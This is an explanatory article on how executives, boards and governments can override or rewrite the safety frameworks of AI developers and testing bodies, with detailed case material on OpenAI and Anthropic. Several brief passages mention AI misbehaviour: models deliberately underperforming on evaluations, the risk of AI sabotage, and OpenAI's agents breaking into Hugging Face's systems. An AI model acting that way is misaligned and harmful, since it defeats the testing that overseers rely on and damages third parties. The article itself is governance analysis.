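# Political override of technical safety standards at AI developers and regulators

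## What a safety standard contains and what counts as overriding it

Companies that build advanced AI models, and the public bodies that test those models, write safety standards that set out how they will judge whether a model is dangerous and what must happen before anyone trains it further or releases it. Technical staff (the researchers, engineers and evaluators who measure risk) supply most of the findings these standards depend on and usually recommend how to respond, but they rarely make the final decision. A chief executive, company board, minister or president can rewrite the standard, reject a recommendation, or reassign the people who apply the standard.

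Political override occurs when someone with authority over technical staff replaces the staff's decision with their own without new technical evidence. "Political" includes company executives as well as elected leaders and the appointees they choose and can remove, because in both settings someone uses authority to settle a question that the staff had answered from evidence. An override can loosen or tighten a standard. It can also be the right decision, and the person who makes it may know as much science as the staff do.

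### Company frameworks and public testing

A safety framework is a published policy in which a company links dangerous model abilities to required safeguards and names the people who decide. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, issued its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) in September 2023 and had amended it eight times by July 2026, when version 3.4 (*Responsible Scaling Policy*, 2026) took effect. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) serves the same purpose at the company that develops ChatGPT. Both companies reserve these policies for extreme outcomes. OpenAI, for instance, counts a harm as "severe" if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

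The frameworks began as voluntary promises, and legislators have since borrowed from them. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, describes such frameworks as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act. In May 2026 OpenAI published a separate document to show how its practices fit the Californian and European rules, and called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach (OpenAI, 2026). A company that edits its framework may therefore be editing the practices it later presents to a regulator.

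The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, writes public technical guidance that companies may follow or ignore. A small centre within NIST tests AI models. It was the AI Safety Institute until June 2025, when Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). By October 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). CAISI here refers to the centre in every period.

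The centre's work has changed less than its name. According to FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute*, after the 2025 renaming it kept its main tasks of evaluating models, writing security guidance and acting as industry's first point of contact in government. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the official page under the newest name, still lists voluntary agreements, guidelines and help with voluntary standards. Edwards (2026), in *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*, counted more than 40 completed evaluations by May 2026, some of them on unreleased models, and developers often handed over versions with safeguards weakened or removed so that evaluators could see what the models could do.

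The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is a government body that also tests advanced models. CAISI's allocation is $10 million a year, about one-eighth of UK AISI's budget, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House*, an Associated Press report carried by ABC News (2026). The report draws a contrast with American car safety, where government researchers crash the cars, publish the data and then prescribe national standards. CAISI's agreements and guidance are voluntary, so developers largely decide for themselves how to respond to test results.

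### The five parts of a standard

A complete standard has five parts: a measurement, a capability threshold, a required safeguard, a rule for deciding under uncertainty, and a procedure for amending the standard. Company frameworks contain all five in some form, while public guidance often contains only the measurement and advice.

A safety standard starts with measurement. OpenAI runs automated tests and sets an "indicative threshold" in advance, the score at which a model may have become dangerous. If the scores leave doubt, its reviewers can ask for slower "deep dives", such as expert red-teaming (deliberate attempts to draw out harmful behaviour) or studies in a working laboratory. Evaluators test a version of the model that almost never refuses a request, because a determined attacker might find a way round the refusals. OpenAI also treats the results of any single round of testing as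 a lower bound on what the model can do, because people keep finding better ways to use a model after its release.

A capability threshold is the level of dangerous ability at which the framework calls for stronger safeguards. OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology is the point at which a model gives "meaningful" help to novices who want to create a known biological or chemical threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. Anthropic's nearest equivalent concerns models that "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree. Neither company quantifies "meaningful" or "significantly". Anthropic does use a number in its threshold for automated AI research, which depends partly on a doubling of the rate of AI progress. The company reworded that definition in April 2026 and again in July, conceding that the idea "has proven difficult to operationalize".

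The required safeguard is what the developer must have in place once a model crosses the threshold. For a model rated High in biology, OpenAI requires security controls against theft and protections against misuse before outside release. At the next level, "Critical", it promises to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. Once a model crosses Anthropic's threshold, the company applies its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections, which include classifiers that screen for dangerous requests, access controls, and bounties for people who find ways around the defences.

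Evaluators seldom get a clear answer, so a standard also needs a rule for deciding under uncertainty. Frameworks spell out this rule least. OpenAI bases its threshold decisions on test results and "holistic judgment" about all the evidence. It is more exact about models that may be deliberately underperforming on tests, saying evaluators should either find a way to overcome the underperformance or use a conservative upper bound on the model's true ability. In 2024, Anthropic moved from tests specified in advance to requiring an affirmative case that a model is far enough from the threshold, which puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to call the model safe.

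The last part of a safety standard is the procedure for amending it. At OpenAI, an internal advisory group reviews proposed changes and company leadership decides. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a designated officer propose changes and the board approves them. Whoever controls this procedure can change any of the other parts, including what the company counts as dangerous.

### Technical questions and choices about acceptable risk

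Some parts of a safety standard are plainly a matter for technical staff. Engineers can measure how often a classifier misses a dangerous request. Biologists can judge whether a test resembles the work of growing a virus. If someone gets these things wrong, better evidence can show the error.

Other parts of a safety standard set how much danger a company or country will accept. No experiment can show that "severe" harm starts at thousands of casualties rather than hundreds. Tests can measure how much danger remains after safeguards are applied, but OpenAI's reviewers must also judge whether it is "sufficiently" small. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) promised safeguards that would keep risks "below acceptable levels", which required someone to decide what was acceptable. The 2026 version makes this judgement more visible by requiring each of the company's Risk Reports to explain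 whether the benefits of its models justify the risks.

Most disputes concern parts of a standard that combine technical findings with judgments about acceptable risk. For a threshold for dangerous biological help to be meaningful, it has to be written by an expert who understands the molecules and laboratory skills involved. Where to set it also depends on how bad a missed danger would be, how much good the model would do in the meantime, and who would be affected by each. Required safeguards also combine a measurable claim, such as the share of attacks a filter stops, with a judgment about how many successful attacks to tolerate.

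### Override and revision

An override is a decision by someone with authority that replaces or sets aside the finding or recommendation of the responsible technical staff without new technical evidence. A revision is a change to a standard made through its own amendment procedure, with reasons. A decision can be both. A board that follows its procedure and publishes its reasons has revised the standard, and it has also overridden its staff if the change goes against their recommendation without new evidence about the model. A revision that a company makes because its own evaluators asked for it is not an override.

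Telling the cases apart requires knowing what the technical staff recommended, who changed the recommendation, what evidence they had, and what reason they gave. Outsiders can often learn all of this except what the staff recommended.

In May 2025 Anthropic made a small amendment to its RSP that narrowed the range of attackers its ASL-3 security measures must stop. The policy had previously excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders"; after the amendment it excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones. According to the change log, the biological threat the company had in mind involves large numbers of people gaining access to an unguarded model, which is more likely to result from someone bypassing the safeguards than from someone stealing the model, and few employees could steal it anyway. Security specialists could assess this argument about threat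 models, but the log contains no new measurement and omits what Anthropic's own security staff advised. Anthropic gave reasons for the revision, but the published log doesn't contain enough information to determine whether it was also an override.

The February 2026 rewrite of the RSP was far larger, and Anthropic (2026) explained its thinking in a post on the day of release. A long explanation helps readers judge whether a change was wise, but it is less useful for judging whether the technical staff agreed with it.

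### A worked example from a biology laboratory

The best public evidence on whether AI helps beginners with laboratory work comes from a randomised trial. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience and gave them 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to work through tasks that together model making a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus they produced was a harmless stand-in of the kind gene therapists use. Half the participants had only the internet, while the rest also had the leading AI models of mid-2025, with the safety classifiers switched off.

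The main outcome was completing the three core tasks, and the groups hardly differed, with 5.2% succeeding with AI and 6.6% without. This result carries little information because so few people finished. The trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success. The investigators therefore pooled the results across tasks in a statistical model built after the fact, and estimated that AI multiplied success on a typical task by 1.42. Given the data and the model's assumptions, there is a 95% probability that the true multiple lies between 0.74 and 2.62 (the 95% credible interval).

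Suppose a framework requires stronger safeguards once a model at least doubles a novice's chance of success. No company uses that threshold, but it is a reasonable example because the investigators planned their trial around slightly more than a doubling. If the developer uses the trial's central estimate, 1.42, the model has not crossed the threshold, and the developer can release it under existing safeguards. If the developer uses the same trial's upper bound, 2.62, the model might have crossed it, and the developer must strengthen the safeguards.

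A little arithmetic brings out what separates them. If the model's uncertainty is roughly bell-shaped on a logarithmic scale, which fits the published figures well, the chance that the true multiple exceeds 2 is about 13%. Call that chance *p*. Let *L* be the expected loss from leaving safeguards off when the model really is over the line, and *C* the cost of imposing them when it is not. Imposing safeguards is the better bet when

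*p* × *L* > (1 − *p*) × *C*,

which here means when *L* is more than about 6.7 times *C*. Someone who thinks that a missed danger would be ten times as bad as a needless restriction should want the safeguards. Someone who puts it at three times should not. Statistics can supply *p*. It has nothing to offer on whether a delayed medical discovery weighs more or less than a slightly higher chance of an attack.

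So the choice between acting on the central estimate and acting on the upper bound is a value judgement, and a chief executive or minister who makes it has not tampered with the science. Changing the 1.42, or trimming the interval because the upper end is inconvenient, would be tampering. Suppose the staff recommended safeguards because the upper bound exceeds 2, except in the last case, where they cleared the model.

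| What the leader does | What kind of decision it is |
|---|---|
| Declines the safeguards because 1.42 is below 2, and records that reason | An override, on a question of acceptable risk |
| Raises the threshold to 3 through the amendment procedure, with published reasons | A revision that is also an override |
| Orders a larger trial, gets an interval of 0.9 to 1.6, and then declines the safeguards | Neither, because new technical evidence changed the answer |
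| Has the staff rerun the analysis until the upper bound falls below 2 | An override of the finding itself |
| Imposes safeguards although the staff had cleared the model | An override that tightens |

In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced that it could not "rule out" that Astra, then an unreleased model, had reached its Critical level for cyberattack. Treating that uncertainty as a reason to act is an upper-bound rule. In February 2026, Anthropic faced a similar doubt about whether its Claude Opus 4.6 model had crossed a threshold for automating AI research. In its log of policy changes, Anthropic (2026) reported that it had determined the model had not, but admitted that ruling this out took assessments "more subjective than we would like". It still took part of the precaution by publishing a report on the risk of sabotage by the model.

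### How values get into the measurement

The division between estimating a risk and deciding what to do about it is the subject of an old argument in the philosophy of science. Richard Rudner, in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953), pointed out that evidence never proves a hypothesis completely. A scientist who accepts one has decided that the evidence is strong enough, and how strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. We want to be surer that a drug contains no lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Philosophers call this problem inductive risk.

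Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists can report probabilities and leave the decisions to others, without accepting or rejecting anything themselves. The interval published for the biology trial roughly follows this approach. Rudner had anticipated the reply, arguing that to report a probability is already to accept the claim that the probability has that value.

Heather Douglas took this further in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000). Her examples came from studies of dioxin, where researchers had to decide how to classify borderline tumours in rat livers, and each classification risked a different kind of error. Researchers make such choices long before they report a probability. The biology trial involved many of them. The researchers pooled the tasks using one of several statistical models they compared. That model gave 1.42 for the pooled tasks and 1.32 for the three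 core tasks alone. They used mostly undergraduates as novices and provided the laboratory and materials, which a real attacker would have to find. When they counted partial progress instead of finished tasks, the AI group was ahead at 21 of 22 steps.

The choice of what to measure can matter even more than how to treat the uncertainty. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that AI help raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17% when they answered biology questions and wrote code at a computer. The headline figure is 4.16 times, with an interval from 2.63 to 6.87, but it appears to be an odds ratio, and the ratio of the accuracy rates is nearer 3.5. Either way, the result clears a threshold of 2 on both the central estimate and the lower bound. A leader who could choose which of the two studies counts would have little need to change a threshold to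 get the result they wanted.

Douglas's later work limits how values may shape the estimate by separating two roles they can play. Values may help decide how much evidence is enough or which error to guard against more carefully, but they may not serve as a reason to believe something. The expense of a delay, for example, is not evidence that an AI model is safe. This distinction is the best available test for borderline cases. An executive who asks for a cautious statistical model before the results come in, and explains why, is managing the risk of error. One who asks for a different statistical model because the first gave an unwelcome answer is choosing evidence to fit a preferred conclusion. The two requests may be worded identically, so the difference lies in their timing and the reason for them.

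### Who should decide

If standards contain value judgements at every level, someone must make them, and Rudner's argument does not establish who should. He showed that scientists cannot avoid such judgements, but not that they have any special right to make them for everyone else.

The strongest case for political authority in government comes from Elena Kagan, then a law professor and now a justice of the US Supreme Court. In *Presidential Administration* (2001) she defended presidents who direct the work of regulatory agencies. Voters can hold a president responsible, but they do not know who the agency's experts are and cannot remove them. A president can also coordinate agencies that would otherwise each pursue their own concern. And expertise in a field such as toxicology does not entitle anyone to decide how much the public should pay to avoid a cancer. Applied to AI, the argument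 favours letting elected officials decide whether a country should act on a central estimate or an upper bound.

Kagan's argument has two limits. First, her reasons concern policy choices, and an election gives nobody authority over what a trial found. Second, voters can punish a president for a decision only if they can find out that the president made it, and they don't see a quiet instruction to a testing centre. This is one reason opinion is divided over an arrangement at CAISI. ABC News, relying on two unnamed former officials, says that officials there were asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that the centre might soften its findings in deference to industry, while others think that closeness to the president could bring it prominence and money, and both could turn out to be right.

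Kagan's argument does not apply to companies, because chief executives have no voters. Executives' claim rests instead on answering to a board and, to some degree, the courts, and on seeing things that an evaluator of a single model does not. For example, Anthropic justified its 2026 rewrite by arguing that if one developer paused while others with weaker protections continued, the careless developers would set the pace and the world might end up less safe. Whether that is right depends on rivals' plans and on politics, about which a biosecurity evaluator has no special knowledge. But the people who weigh the argument also gain from accepting it, because it lets the company keep going.

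Technical staff have interests too. Those at a company are paid by it, and many researchers chose this field because they already held strong views about the danger. Outside research can also have ties to industry. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, helped fund the biology trial and had a seat on its advisory board, though Hong and colleagues report that funders had no authority over the design. Experts can also present policy choices as scientific findings. *The Science Charade in Toxic Risk Regulation* (1995), by the law professor Wendy Wagner, documents how American agencies did this with toxic chemicals, partly because courts and opponents find a technical answer harder to attack. A lab does the same if it chooses to rely on the central estimate and then announces that "our evaluations show the model is safe".

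There is nonetheless a good case for deferring to technical staff. They know how a test can mislead. A trial in which almost nobody succeeds, for example, cannot show that AI makes no difference, but a busy executive who reads "no significant difference" in an abstract might not know that. Deference also helps preserve thresholds set in advance. Setting them early is worthwhile because people reason badly once they can see what they would have to give up to comply. If a leader may reinterpret a threshold after the results arrive, with a launch date in view, it no longer restrains the person who most needs restraint. Deferring to staff is one way to prevent that.

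How far leaders should defer to experts depends on whether the experts agree. Where they agree on a fact, overruling them needs a very good explanation. Where they have no agreed answer to a question about tolerable risk, deferring to them means adopting the risk tolerance of whoever happens to be on the team. Hong and colleagues note, for example, that researchers have no consensus on what counts as meaningful help to a novice. Wagner's later essay, *A Place for Agency Expertise* (2015), suggests letting experts give their account of the evidence under the ordinary norms of science, keeping that account separate from the political decision, and having officials take responsibility for what they decide. Douglas's dioxin slides show that some value choices are part of the experts' account, and no procedure will remove them all. But the experts can say which choices they made, and a leader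 can then disagree with those openly without changing the data.

Some leaders of AI developers are scientists themselves. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has a doctorate in physics, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. Leaders like these can read a credible interval as well as their evaluators can, and may spot a weak analysis faster. But an evaluator's job is to say what the model can do, while a chief executive also has to consider revenue, rivals and several thousand employees, so the same person might well make a different recommendation in each role.

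## Who can approve, reject or amend safety decisions inside AI companies

AI companies differ in how they divide decision rights, the formal powers to recommend, approve, reject, amend or veto. OpenAI has published enough detail to trace a safety decision from the first test result to the board.

### A release decision at OpenAI

When OpenAI wants to release a new model, staff run the automated tests and compile the results in a Capabilities Report, which goes to the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), an internal panel of leaders from across the company. The SAG can decide whether the model has crossed a capability threshold, or ask for deeper testing.

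If the model has crossed a threshold, OpenAI staff write a Safeguards Report. It lists the protections against each route to severe harm, gives evidence of how well they work, and assesses the remaining risk. The Safety Advisory Group (SAG) can then recommend release, ask for more evidence, or find the safeguards inadequate and propose stronger ones or a narrower release. OpenAI asks the group to keep its demands as "targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk, so its recommendation already takes the launch into account when it reaches executives.

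Every SAG recommendation goes to "OpenAI Leadership", which means the chief executive or someone he designates. Leadership can approve or reject it, and decides how much remaining risk to accept. Leadership can also act without hearing from the SAG, because under the framework the group cannot "filibuster", or hold up a decision by withholding its view. The SAG makes the final decision on narrower matters. It approves the threat models (accounts of how a given harm could come about) and decides whether the framework covers a borderline model. The decision about coverage matters because a model outside the framework never enters the process.

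The Safety and Security Committee (SSC), made up of board members, sits above the chief executive. Under the framework, it can review decisions and demand reports, and the full board can reverse a decision or order a different course.

The process needs people to run the tests, and the framework lets leadership decide what resources they get. In August 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had in July disbanded its Preparedness team, which it had set up to do this work. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains. Whichever account is right, a chief executive can reorganise the evaluators without amending the framework.

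### What the board stopped receiving

Who decides and who can overrule them has hardly changed since OpenAI (2023) released the beta version of the framework in December 2023. Under the beta, the chief executive already made the decisions, the board could overrule him, and the SAG had no power to filibuster. What reaches the board has changed more.

The beta version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework required the Preparedness team to send the board a monthly report. It also required the chair of the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) to share each case with the board when forwarding it to leadership, and said the board would get the relevant documents "without needing to proactively ask". The April 2025 version drops these requirements. It gives the board's Safety and Security Committee "visibility into processes" and the right to require information, which helps only if the committee knows what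 to ask for. It also no longer requires leadership to consult the board when appointing SAG members.

OpenAI also narrowed its rules on records. In the beta, it promised to document "reports and decisions" and make them visible to the board and, with redactions, to staff. In 2025 it promised to document the reports that reach the SAG and the SAG's decision and reasoning. Employees may ask for a summary of the test results and the recommendation, but no clause requires a record of leadership's response. If the chief executive rejected a recommendation, an employee could obtain the recommendation but might have to infer the rejection from the model's launch. OpenAI promises to publish its reasoning for major releases, but nothing obliges it to mention that the SAG disagreed.

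Amendments go through the same approval process as releases. The beta version asked anyone proposing a change to submit evidence for and against it, but the 2025 version has no such requirement.

By 2025 OpenAI had a board committee dedicated to safety, so it may have deleted the provision for monthly reports to the full board because they seemed redundant. But the change log describes the governance edits as clarification and doesn't mention the deletions, so readers have to compare the two texts to find them.

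### The 2026 documents

Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition critical of OpenAI's corporate restructuring, found in September 2026 that the April 2025 version of OpenAI's safety framework was still the latest. OpenAI had announced in August that it would revise the framework, after finding that its Astra model might have reached the Critical level for cyberattack and after its AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) links to an Axios report on the revision. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Fortune, 2026) describes the accompanying pause as the first time OpenAI had stopped any part of its development over safety.

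OpenAI's announcement, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), covers monitoring, alignment and security, but proposes no change to who makes recommendations or decisions. It doesn't state who ordered the pause or whether the SAG had asked for one, so an outsider can't tell whether leadership accepted a recommendation, went further than its advisers wanted, or acted before they had finished.

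One operational rule in the announcement gives technical staff a power to stop activity that the framework doesn't give the SAG. When the monitoring system detects a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

Many safety decisions never reach the formal process. Not For Private Gain recounts that on 27 June, more than two weeks before the worst of the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI's responders linked suspicious agent activity to a cyber evaluation and advised that stopping it "was not required". The company resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July after patching a server that the agents had crashed. It is not publicly known whether anyone told the SSC. A board committee with a veto over releases, such as the SSC, has little influence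 over decisions engineers make during a test.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, its compliance document of May 2026, sets out a more orderly amendment process. Seven named parties, including the Safety Advisory Group, the Head of Preparedness, the General Counsel and executive leadership, can propose a change. The legal department runs the process and determines which updates the document needs. OpenAI must present material changes to the Safety and Security Committee and to the board of its Irish subsidiary, which is responsible for European compliance, and must publish the changes and its reasons for them within 30 days.

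The two boards receive these changes "for oversight", but the Frontier Governance Framework does not require their approval. It refers readers to the Preparedness Framework for detail on how OpenAI governs releases. Not For Private Gain points out that a breach of the Frontier Governance Framework can bring penalties under California's SB 53. However, the fullest account of who decides is in the Preparedness Framework, which is voluntary and which leadership can amend.

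### What California and Delaware required

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) has stronger powers than the Preparedness Framework suggests, and most of the public evidence for them comes from two state attorneys general. OpenAI began as a nonprofit. In 2025 it reorganised its business as a public benefit corporation (a for-profit company with a stated social mission) controlled by the nonprofit. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities, could have objected to the reorganisation but set conditions instead.

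The committee had been independent for about a year. OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) announced that it would become an oversight committee of the board, led by Zico Kolter, a machine-learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University. The committee had authority to delay a release until the company dealt with safety concerns.

The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) keeps the SSC inside the nonprofit. The for-profit company must sign a contract giving the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's safety and security actions, and send it to the attorney general. The committee can require protective measures, up to halting a release, even when the model meets the risk thresholds for release and technical staff have cleared it.

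Other conditions concern independence. On safety and security questions, the company's directors and the members of the SSC may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The clause does not mention the chief executive acting as an executive, though he makes the decision first. The committee's chair cannot sit on the company's board but can attend all its meetings and receives the information the board regularly gets. The nonprofit must notify the attorney general before any material change to the committee's authority, and a San Francisco court has jurisdiction over disputes.

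Delaware's conditions overlap with these. Its statement, which the local radio station WGMD reprinted as *DE Attorney General Kathy Jennings Completes Review of OpenAI Recapitalization*, includes the same power to halt releases. Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) adds that the attorney general must receive advance notice of significant changes in corporate governance. Both states also required that, within a year, at least two of the nonprofit's directors, including Kolter, not sit on the company's board. According to Not For Private Gain, Kolter was still the only such director in September 2026. OpenAI had until late October to comply.

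Kolter testified in the *Musk v. Altman* trial that the committee had twice formally requested the delay of a model, that its requests for more data had delayed others, and that nobody had pushed back. In the testimony that Not For Private Gain quotes, he did not identify the models or give the reasons. The two delays are better evidence that the committee has power in practice than anything in the legal documents, but they do not show what would happen if it refused a launch on which the company's revenue depended.

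The contract has not been published, so outsiders do not know which decisions count as "safety and security" and need the committee's approval. These decisions might include training a dangerous model, or only releasing one.

### Anthropic's two signatures and its Trust

Two people at Anthropic share the decision that one person makes at OpenAI. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) is a staff member whose job is to ensure that the company designs and carries out the RSP properly. Under the 2025 text, staff sent their assessment of a model to the chief executive and the RSO, who together determined whether it was safely below the threshold and whether Anthropic could release it. Read literally, that gave the RSO a veto, though the policy had no rule for resolving a disagreement between the two.

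If they chose to go ahead, they first had to send the board their decision, the assessment, and any feedback from inside and outside the company. This protects better against a quiet override than OpenAI's 2025 rules do, because the directors would receive critical comments without having to ask.

Anthropic's board must approve any amendment to the company's Responsible Scaling Policy. The board consults the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a small group of people with no financial stake in Anthropic, but the Trust cannot vote on an amendment or block it. The Trust does hold a special class of shares that lets it choose a majority of the directors, so trustees who disliked an amendment could later replace directors who had voted for it.

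Anthropic disclosed in 2023 that a large enough supermajority of shareholders could change the Trust's powers without the trustees' consent. The company saw this as a failsafe for an experimental structure, but it also means that enough investors acting together could remove the Trust's check on the board.

### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

The other large developers publish far less about who decides. In the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind left the decision to "appropriate" corporate governance bodies, with two internal councils and one at its parent company, Google, as examples. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, leads one of them, the AGI Safety Council. The bodies judge a safety case, which is a structured argument from staff that the model's risks are acceptable. Outsiders can't tell which council would prevail if they disagreed.

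Under Meta's Frontier AI Framework of February 2025, a leadership team receives the test results and can ask for more tests, require more safeguards or approve the release. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, holds a majority of the shareholder votes, so Meta's directors could overrule him, but he could remove them. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, planned in its Risk Management Framework of August 2025 to assign a "risk owner" to each main danger, such as cyberattacks. The framework did not name anyone with the final say over a release.

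The table compares the powers described in each company's published documents. For Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, it covers only the 2025 versions just described, and later versions may differ.

| Company | Who recommends | Who decides | Who can veto | Who can amend the text | Who appoints the advisers | Must the company record an override? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive or designate | Safety and Security Committee, by contract; the full board can reverse | Leadership, after advice from the SAG; the board can reverse | Leadership | No explicit duty; OpenAI documents the SAG's decision but need not document leadership's reply |
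| Anthropic | Staff who assess the model | Chief executive and RSO together (2025 text) | Either of them, by implication | Board, on a proposal from the chief executive and RSO, after consulting the Trust | The 2025 text names nobody as appointing the RSO | No explicit duty; the 2025 text sent internal feedback to the board before release |
| Google DeepMind | Staff who write the safety case | Internal governance councils | The councils | Not stated | Not stated | No stated duty |
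| Meta | Research and product teams, with other reviewers | A leadership team | The same team | Not stated | Not stated | No stated duty |
| xAI | Risk owners, by implication | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | No stated duty |

A company may have an internal rule that its public documents leave out, but staff, journalists and regulators can't appeal to a rule they have never seen.

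### Where formal powers are weak

OpenAI's chief executive appoints the members and chair of the Safety Advisory Group for one-year terms and can reappoint them, so a member who opposes a launch may soon need his support to stay. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer is less obviously dependent on the chief executive. In 2024 the company gave the post to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer, who is senior enough to risk annoying the chief executive. But Kaplan also has a large personal stake in the company's success, which may give him a conflict of interest.

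An executive is more likely to share bad news with an adviser he trusts, and a stranger imposed by the board might be left out of important conversations. These are reasons to let executives choose their advisers, but they are weaker when the adviser's job is to tell the board whether the executive has judged correctly.

Boards depend on management for most of what they know. OpenAI's leadership briefs the SSC on the safety evaluations of major models. It helps that the company also promised the committee regular contact with its safety and security staff, and that employees have channels for raising concerns. But the SSC consists of part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that it has its own staff. Directors with other full-time jobs may not have the days it takes to read a technical report closely enough to find what it leaves out.

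It is also hard to judge powers that nobody is known to have used. Anthropic has not announced that its RSO refused a release or that the Trust removed a director. This could be because executives take these powers seriously and never propose anything that would trigger them, or because the people who hold the powers would never dare to use them.

OpenAI's history gives a reason to suspect the second. In November 2023 its board used its strongest power and dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Most of the staff threatened to leave, Altman returned within five days, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board. They had the legal right to dismiss him but could not make the decision last. Delaying one model for a few weeks is a much smaller step than dismissing a chief executive, which may be why the SSC has managed it twice.

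Giving the technical adviser a veto is the obvious remedy, but it changes who gets the job. A chief executive may be happy to appoint a strict adviser, for good advice or for appearances, when the advice can be ignored, but has a strong reason to choose someone agreeable if that person can block a launch.

Some invented numbers show how this could backfire. Over twenty launches, suppose a strict adviser would object to six, and the chief executive accepts half of those objections. Three launches stop. Now give the post a veto, and suppose the executive responds by appointing a lenient adviser who objects to only two. Two launches stop, so the veto has reduced the number. In general, the veto stops more launches only when

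*l* > *f* × *s*,

where *s* is the number of objections a strict adviser would raise, *f* is the share the executive would have accepted as advice, and *l* is the number a lenient adviser would raise. If the executive would have accepted only one objection in six, the veto comes out ahead. And the count isn't everything, since the lenient adviser's two objections might be to the two most dangerous models.

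A veto is most useful where a leader routinely ignores advice and someone else appoints the person who holds the veto. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) partly meets the second condition, because the nonprofit's board, not the chief executive, appoints its chair, Zico Kolter. But every member of that board except Kolter also sat on the company's board in September 2026, and the California agreement gives the attorney general no say over who succeeds him.

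## How company leaders rewrite a safety framework

A chief executive who does not want to reject a staff recommendation can change the framework so that it no longer requires one. These rewrites tend to follow the same steps. First, a commitment comes close to forcing the company to give something up, or a competitor moves ahead under looser rules. Leaders or their staff then draft new text, the body with authority over the framework approves it, and the company publishes the new version with its reasons.

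Most of the rewriting happens out of public view. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz quotes an Anthropic employee, Drake Thomas, who recalls early discussions in January 2025 of something like the company's 2026 rewrite. Many staff could read similar drafts for at least three months before publication, while the public first saw the text on the day it took effect.

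The cases below involve four kinds of edit: removing a risk category, turning a requirement into a recommendation, making a duty depend on what competitors do, and narrowing a definition shortly before a release. These edits change what the company must do about test results, but not the results themselves.

### What Anthropic changed in version 3.0

In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, of September 2023, Anthropic said it would "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its models advanced faster than its safeguards. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the last version before the rewrite, still described the policy as a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. Anthropic also promised to define the safeguards for each capability threshold before training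 or releasing any model that reached it.

*Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (February 2026) replaced Anthropic's duty to pause development under stated conditions with two lists. One sets out what the company plans to do regardless of what its competitors do, and the other recommends what the whole industry should do. Anthropic wrote that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally", referring to the industry recommendations. Five weeks later, in version 3.1, Anthropic added that it remained free to pause development whenever it saw fit, which it said had also been true under version 3.0.

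Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's safety framework, a model that could dramatically speed up AI research required, at a minimum, protection against state-backed attempts to steal its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Version 3.0 keeps that level of protection only as a recommendation to the industry. At the equivalent threshold, Anthropic itself plans to carry out ambitious security research, log and monitor its internal AI development, and publish the results.

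Version 2.2 had a lower threshold, which a model would reach once it could do the whole job of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. The company would then have to make a written case that the risks from misaligned goals were under control. On 10 February it decided, with some doubt, that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached this threshold. Two weeks later it abolished the threshold. The Opus decision can't have prompted the rewrite, bad as the timing looks, because similar drafts had been circulating inside the company for months.

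GovAI also found that Anthropic had removed radiological and nuclear risks from its safety framework, along with cyber operations, which it had been assessing without a formal threshold. Anthropic did not explain the removals. It added a category for sabotage by AI systems that a company relies on heavily.

Anthropic kept the ASL-3 protections, the Responsible Scaling Officer, an anonymous channel for reporting violations, and a yearly outside check on whether it follows its own procedures. It must now also maintain a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals against which it grades itself, though it says these are not "hard commitments". Every three to six months, it must also publish a new Risk Report that covers its released models and the riskier internal ones, gives an overall assessment of the danger, and explains why the company went ahead.

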